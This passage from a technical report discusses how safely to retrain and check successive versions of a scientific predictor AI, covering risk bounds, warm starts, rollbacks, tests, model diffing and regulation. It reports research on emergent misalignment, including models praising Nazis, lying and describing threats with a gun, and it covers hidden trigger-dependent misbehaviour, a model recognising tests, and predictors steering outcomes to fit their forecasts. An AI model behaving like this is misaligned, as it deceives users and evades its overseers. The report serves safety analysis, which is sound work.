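| Version | Trained from random weights | Warm start from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand |
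| 4 | 1 in a billion | No limit |

The theorem therefore no longer supports any claim about the fourth version. This doesn't mean that version is probably dangerous, because training is unlikely to have its worst possible effect every time.

The theorem assumes that the dataset stays fixed during a run, so it doesn't cover the whole chain treated as one long training run from random weights with a single C_bad. In the chain, people use the early versions while training is still going on, and the later records include the results of that use.

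The symmetry condition doesn't solve the problem either. Consequence-invariant training preserves whatever symmetry the starting point has. If random networks are as likely to favour the left incubator as the right, so are the networks trained from them. But if training starts from an old version that favours the left one, an invariant update treats it exactly as it would treat a mirror-image version that favours the right, so the bias may remain. A more detailed bound in the paper's appendix has a separate term for how far the starting distribution departs from a neutral one, and a warm start would tend to make that term large.

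The one good argument for warm starts is a simpler result in the appendix, which doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, and if the guarded posterior is safe, so is the predictor. In that limit the starting weights don't matter. But developers choose warm starts so that they can stop training early, and the updates that use the least computation are the furthest from the limit. Updating only the last layer is an extreme case, because it leaves everything the lower layers encode unchanged.

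### Ten versions or 520

The paper's theorem applies to a single version. Developers can extend it to a series with the union bound. Under this basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on one another.

Suppose each version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody has a real estimate. Over ten years, yearly retraining produces ten versions, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is at most 10 × 0.0001 = 0.1%. Weekly retraining produces 520 versions, which raises the limit to 5.2%. To keep the ten-year limit at 0.1% with weekly retraining, each version's risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 520,000.

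The actual total depends on how the risks are related.

| How the risks are related | 10 yearly versions | 520 weekly versions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, whatever the relation | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Half of each version's risk comes from one shared cause | 0.055% | 2.6% |
| All versions are dangerous or none is | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Successive versions would share most of their data, code and developers, so the real case probably falls between the second and last rows. Correlation lowers the chance of ever having a dangerous version, but it makes the bad case worse, because in the last row a dangerous system would run for all ten years.

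In every row, a dangerous version is in use 0.01% of the time on average. Frequent retraining from random weights may help if harm takes months of sustained deception, because it cuts plans short, but it is worse if one week is enough. Frequent replacement offers less protection with warm starts, because the next version may inherit the fault.

### Why a good record proves less than it seems to

It is tempting to argue that version 40 is probably safe because the previous 39 were. Engineers face the same question when they replace a safety system in a nuclear plant. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how far the old system's record supports the new one. If the old system is known to fail on a fraction p of occasions, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, the expected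 failure rate of the new one could be as high as

1 − (1 − p) × c.

The formula makes the worst-case assumption that a replacement worse than the old system fails every time. If the old system fails once in 10,000 occasions and the assessor is 99% confident that the replacement is at least as good, the limit on the replacement's failure rate is about 1 in 100, almost all of it due to the 1% doubt. At 99.99% confidence, the limit is about 2 in 10,000.

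They also found that assessors can be too optimistic even when they are certain that the new system is better. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 10% or 0.01%, and that its replacement would cut a 10% rate to 1% but leave a 0.01% rate unchanged. Each system then passes 50 tests. The tests would almost certainly have exposed a 10% failure rate, so the old system's expected rate falls to about 0.06%. A 1% rate is harder to detect and often survives 50 tests, so the new system's expected rate is about 0.38%. An assessor who used the old system's expected rate for the new one would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about six.

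Repeated passes are weaker evidence of safety when versions may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the data-preparation code has a flaw that affects every version, and that the standard test has a 50% chance of exposing it. If the tests were independent, ten passes would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 1 in 100,000. But the same test on the same flaw will tend to give the same result. If it always does, the first pass reduces the chance to 0.5% and later passes add nothing. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) considers it unrealistic to assume independent failures even between versions of software built to be different. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in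 the calculation and still derive a cautious limit on the chance of failure from tests with no failures.

Updates that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable change, which medical regulators call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines rules for approving updates automatically. Suppose a rule compares each update only with the current version and accepts a loss of half a percentage point in sensitivity, the share of real cases a test detects, as long as something else improves. Twenty such updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

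In their simulations, this kind of deterioration regularly occurred under simple rules. Rules that limited the number of bad approvals over the whole series controlled it without blocking many useful updates, but this result assumed a stable population of patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such guarantees can fail if the data change over time, as scientific data would.

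### Choosing between versions by their results

The 2026 paper explicitly rules out using errors made after release to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. This implies, although the paper doesn't state it, that rolling back to an earlier version can let those errors influence the choice again. If version 7's error rate rises in use and the developers return to version 6, they may have removed a real fault, or they may have favoured a predictor that steers people towards routine experiments, as in the earlier example of versions A and B.

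Rolling back is still the sensible response to an accident. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, and the ability to withdraw a version is an obvious operational control. How a rollback affects the safety argument depends on what the next version inherits.

If the developers trained every version from random weights by a procedure fixed in advance, choosing among versions has a limited effect on the safety argument. The chosen version can be dangerous only if at least one candidate was, so choosing between two versions, on any grounds, raises the limit on the probability of danger from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000. The 5.2% limit for the 520 weekly versions already covers any choice among them.

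That protection disappears if the winner's weights become the starting point for the next round. Suppose developers train two candidates from the current version each week, release both and keep the one with the better record. The number of possible lines of descent doubles every week, and so does the limit. After 14 weeks the limit passes 100%, even if warm starts add no risk of their own. This worst case assumes that a dangerous candidate always looks better in use, but a predictor that influenced its own results might well look better.

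Combining weekly rollbacks with warm starts closely resembles population-based training, the method that led simple learners to exploit hidden incentives in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. They point out that this method gives the outer selection step unusual power because it copies the winners' weights as well as their settings, many times in a run. The weekly cycle shares both features, but the copying happens less often.

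Field results can also influence a new version through the training settings alone. If developers adjust the learning rate or the mix of training data because version 7 did badly in the field, version 8's training depends on those results, even if it starts from random weights. The union bound still holds, but nobody can justify the 1 in 10,000 figure for that version.

A stricter policy would separate the decision to withdraw a version from the decision about how to train the next one. The developers would add the accident or the bad forecasts to D_n', train from random weights and compare candidates only on that fixed data. A candidate could score well by explaining why version 7's forecasts went wrong, but not by causing an easier set of experiments. Field results would take at least one training run to improve the predictor, and the developers would lose the most direct measure of which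 version works best.

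## How can each retrained version be checked in practice?

Developers can repeat fixed tests on each retrained version, measure its calibration on new data, compare its answers and internals with its predecessor's, and search for dangerous predictors among independently trained copies. Each check can expose a fault, but none can show that a version is safe. Small updates to a language model can change its behaviour on subjects far from the one the update covered, so the amount of checking needed depends more on what changed in the training procedure than on how much computation the update used.

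### Small updates with wide effects

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that about 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

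Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples and about 40 training steps. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Given an unfinished sentence about being betrayed, the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure copy described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Larger models were more susceptible, which fits *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), where alignment fell in all four large model families after training on insecure code.

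The misbehaviour usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Adjusting the training looks less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar training loss.

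*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. The researchers measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

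Subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), described earlier, can also change a model in ways its training data don't reveal. How strongly the change shows depends heavily on the prompt. In one test from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a "student" model trained on number lists from a wolf-loving "teacher" named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model named them 8.9% of the time.

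Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in a way that filtering the teacher's text can't prevent. When the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each word, misalignment passed to the student more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's text. This matters for any developer who might save computation by training a new predictor to match the old one's probabilities. However, the students started from the same model as their teachers and used low-rank fine-tuning, which may itself be responsible for subliminal learning.

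### Would a scientific predictor behave like this?

These findings apply most directly to LawZero's short-term plan, which adapts an existing language model as a guardrail. They may apply less to a predictor trained from scratch. The Scientist AI's data would record insecure code as something a person wrote, and its training would reward accurate probabilities rather than imitation of the code. Full retraining also has no final stage devoted to one narrow subject.

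But a network without a chatbot's personality can also generalise widely. Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on artificial strings of symbols. Each task had two valid rules for the answer, and neither was harmful. They taught the network to use the first rule everywhere, then retrained it on the second rule for one task in one domain. It began to use the second rule elsewhere too, especially on similar tasks.

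A predictor could make the same kind of error if developers continued training it on a recent batch of records. If the batch consisted mainly of reassuring results from a faulty toxicity sensor, the predictor might learn to understate the danger of many compounds that the sensor never measured. Cleaner early training might not prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing the amount of pretraining text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI did not protect against later emergent misalignment.

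### Repeating the same tests

Regression testing means running a fixed set of tests on every version and investigating any result that gets worse. It works well for faults that someone has already seen. For example, after the toxic solvent accident described in the previous section, developers could add a hundred questions about solvents in humid rooms and require every later version to answer them sensibly.

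A new version's average loss can improve even as its predictions on a dangerous subject get worse. Suppose its loss improves by 0.01 nats on 99% of questions but worsens by 0.5 nats on the 1% that concern toxic gas. Its overall loss still improves by about 0.005 nats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in language models: those with similar overall rates of misalignment had very different profiles across eight kinds of bad behaviour. A predictor therefore needs a separate score, with its own limit, for each subject and type of harm.

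Whether a model passes a fixed test can also depend on the test's wording. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%. Code-like prompts could also still trigger misbehaviour in another model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Testers should therefore vary the wording and format of their questions, and base some variations on the newest training data.

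The test itself can also fail. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports that three versions of a model appeared to have no faults of the kind being tested for. The researchers then planted 24 faults, and the test detected none of them because the software had loaded the models in a way that made them ignore their input. Without the planted faults, the paper would have wrongly reported that the test found all three versions free of these faults.

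Even a sound test can only put a statistical limit on a version's error rate. If a version answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a dangerous error, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors on questions of that kind is below 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million questions, and the result would still not cover other kinds of question.

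### Calibration on new records

Developers can also score a new version on records that arrived after its training data ended. If about 1,000 experiments each had an accurate forecast of 70%, the success rate would usually fall within a point or two of 70%, so a five-point gap would stand out. For models with a simulator, the simulation-based tests that Säilynoja and colleagues extended can check an updated network in seconds.

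Calibration tests are poor at catching errors in the predicted probabilities of rare hazards. Suppose the predictor gives a procedure a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing gas, but the true rate is 3 in 10,000. Over 10,000 runs, the laboratory would have about a 20% chance of seeing at most one release, and its records would then seem to support the predictor.

New records may also favour the old version. In the earlier funding example, forecasts of 70% and 20% were equally accurate, because each led to the funding decision that made it come true. If the old version forecast 70% and the laboratory funded the project, a new version that would have forecast 20% looks wrong. Including the published forecast and the funding decision in the query removes most of this bias. Scoring both versions on experiments chosen without the predictor's help is a further check.

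Developers can use these scores to reject a candidate before release without breaking the rule on consequences, as long as they test all candidates on the same fixed records. Bengio and colleagues list calibration on the dataset and fixed test suites among the acceptable criteria for selection steps outside the predictor.

### Comparing old and new answers

Comparing two versions doesn't require known right answers, as a fixed test does, so the developers can put 100,000 questions to both predictors and look at the largest changes in log-odds. Some tools for language models work similarly. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in two models' raw output scores to work out what fine-tuning taught one of them. *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for actions that are much more common in one group of AI agents than in another, and leaves people to judge which are misbehaviour.

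For a predictor, Bayes' rule also gives a way to judge whether a change is legitimate. An ideal old version given the new records in its query should give the same answer as the retrained version. In the enzyme example, the old version gives 33% after one positive test. It should give 69% if its query includes the second positive test, and so should a new version trained on both tests. If the new version gives 90%, either training changed something besides the evidence or one of the networks is handling the evidence badly.

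The comparison works only for batches of records small enough to fit in a query, and some of the differences will be due to chance. Training a second copy of the new version from different random weights would show how large those chance differences are. If developers set the threshold so that only one question in 1,000 exceeds it by chance, they would still have to read through about 100 false alarms. The comparison would miss any fault that both versions share.

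### Comparing the networks' internals

Model diffing compares what happens inside two networks and can reveal a change that no one thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that it might have flagged the overly flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in April 2025. Anthropic has used model diffing to track when, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise tests.

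Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for both networks. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Their crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for features found in only one of the networks. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored sensitive topics.

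The method both misses real differences and reports false ones. In tests on artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but also raised more false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature can look new only because fine-tuning changed how the network represents an old one. The review adds that a feature that seems to be missing from the original model doesn't prove that the model lacked the corresponding behaviour.

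Published successes may also overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary update. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. For each model, the paper averaged the difference in activity from the original model over the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of the training as an agent that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, and retraining a scientific predictor would use a very broad mixture of data.

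The methods developers can use also depend on how they retrain. Subtracting one network's activity from another's works only if the same internal positions have similar meanings in both, as they usually do after a warm start. Networks trained from different random weights need a method that translates between them, such as a crosscoder. A warm start makes it easier to see what changed but, as the previous section explained, weakens the argument that the new version is safe.

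### Searching among independent runs

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Developers would train many predictors from independent random starts and group them into narrow bands of training loss. Red teams, who try to provoke failures, would then look for dangerous predictors, especially in the bands where most runs end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but they say that finding none would not prove it.

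If developers train 300 predictors and a perfect search finds no dangerous one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs are dangerous. If the search detects only half of the dangerous ones, the limit is 2%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000, the illustrative risk in the previous section, would take about 30,000 runs with a perfect search. Developers could train that many only if the networks were small, and a fault that appears at scale might not appear in small networks. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, consistent emergent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

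The paper also suggests testing whether training favours dangerous predictors. Among networks in the same loss band, researchers would check whether information available during training, such as gradient size, predicts which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group, such as networks that understate one particular harmless risk. If it predicts this well, training could be concentrating on such networks by accident. If it doesn't, the result would be reassuring only about that stand-in.

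### Rules for products that change

Medical regulators have the most developed rules for software that is repeatedly retrained. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets a manufacturer seek approval for changes before making them. The plan has three parts: a list of the specific changes and how often they will happen, a description of how the manufacturer will make and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each linked to a test with a pass mark set beforehand. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

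One of the rules guards against the gradual buildup of small losses described in the previous section. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a device by comparing it with one that has such a plan must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Developers of a predictor could likewise compare every release with both the first approved version and the latest one. The list of specific changes is harder to copy, because a predictor covering all of science could change its answers on any subject.

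Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The original developer's later work on a model, including fine-tuning, never makes it a new model, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. These rules determine who has legal duties, but they would be a poor guide to when a model needs new safety tests, since fine-tuning on 5,400 code examples takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4o.

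AI developers' own early policies also relied on computing power and time. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its safety evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months. Both companies have since revised their policies.

Test results apply only to the version tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when a provider changes a model, earlier audit results no longer describe it, and nothing in the results shows that they are out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

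A dynamic safety case is meant to prevent this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A dynamic one links each claim in the argument to the evidence and exact version it depends on, and reopens the claim when either changes. For a Scientist AI, the claim that the ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail would depend on D_n. An accident report could reopen that claim the day it arrived, months before the next retraining. Software can flag the affected claims if people have recorded the dependencies, but people still have to decide whether the argument holds.

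### A release schedule in three tiers

A developer could sort updates as follows. The frequencies are illustrative.

| Tier | Type of update | Checks | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, daily | New or corrected records in the external store, with the same weights | Sources and duplicates, a few hundred questions on the affected subject, and the guardrail's answers to related hazards | Faults already in the weights, and effects of the records on questions nobody sampled |
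| Medium, every three months | Training from new random weights on the enlarged dataset, by an unchanged procedure | All fixed tests with planted faults, calibration on new records, comparison of answers and internals | Faults shared by all versions, rare hazards, and hidden behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| Full, at least every two years | A new architecture, scale, data source or use, or any warm start | All the medium checks, a search across independent runs, outside reviewers and a new safety case | Dangerous predictors too rare for the search to find, and hazards that the evidence doesn't reveal |

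A warm start belongs in the full tier, even though it uses little computation, because it breaks an assumption in the argument for the previous version. The same is true of adding the old predictor's answers to the training data, or adjusting the training settings after seeing how a version performed in the field.

Some updates need more than a light check even though they don't change the weights. ECMWF found with AIFS that an unchanged network can do worse when its inputs change meaning. If a laboratory replaces an instrument or changes what a database column means, the developers should run the medium checks before the predictor uses the new data. If a new record reveals an unknown hazard, they should stop the predictor from answering related questions until they have reviewed the safety case.

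Four medium releases a year would produce 40 versions in ten years. At the previous section's illustrative risk per version, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be at most 0.4%. The daily light updates add no newly trained networks to the 40, although they change the evidence the predictor receives.

The schedule also needs a rule for failed checks. Suppose a flaw in the data-preparation code affects every version, but a test detects it only half the time because each run starts from different random weights. If the developers retrain after each failure, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass, and they may release a flawed version. They should record every attempt, including failures, and treat an unexplained failure as a reason to run the full checks on the procedure.
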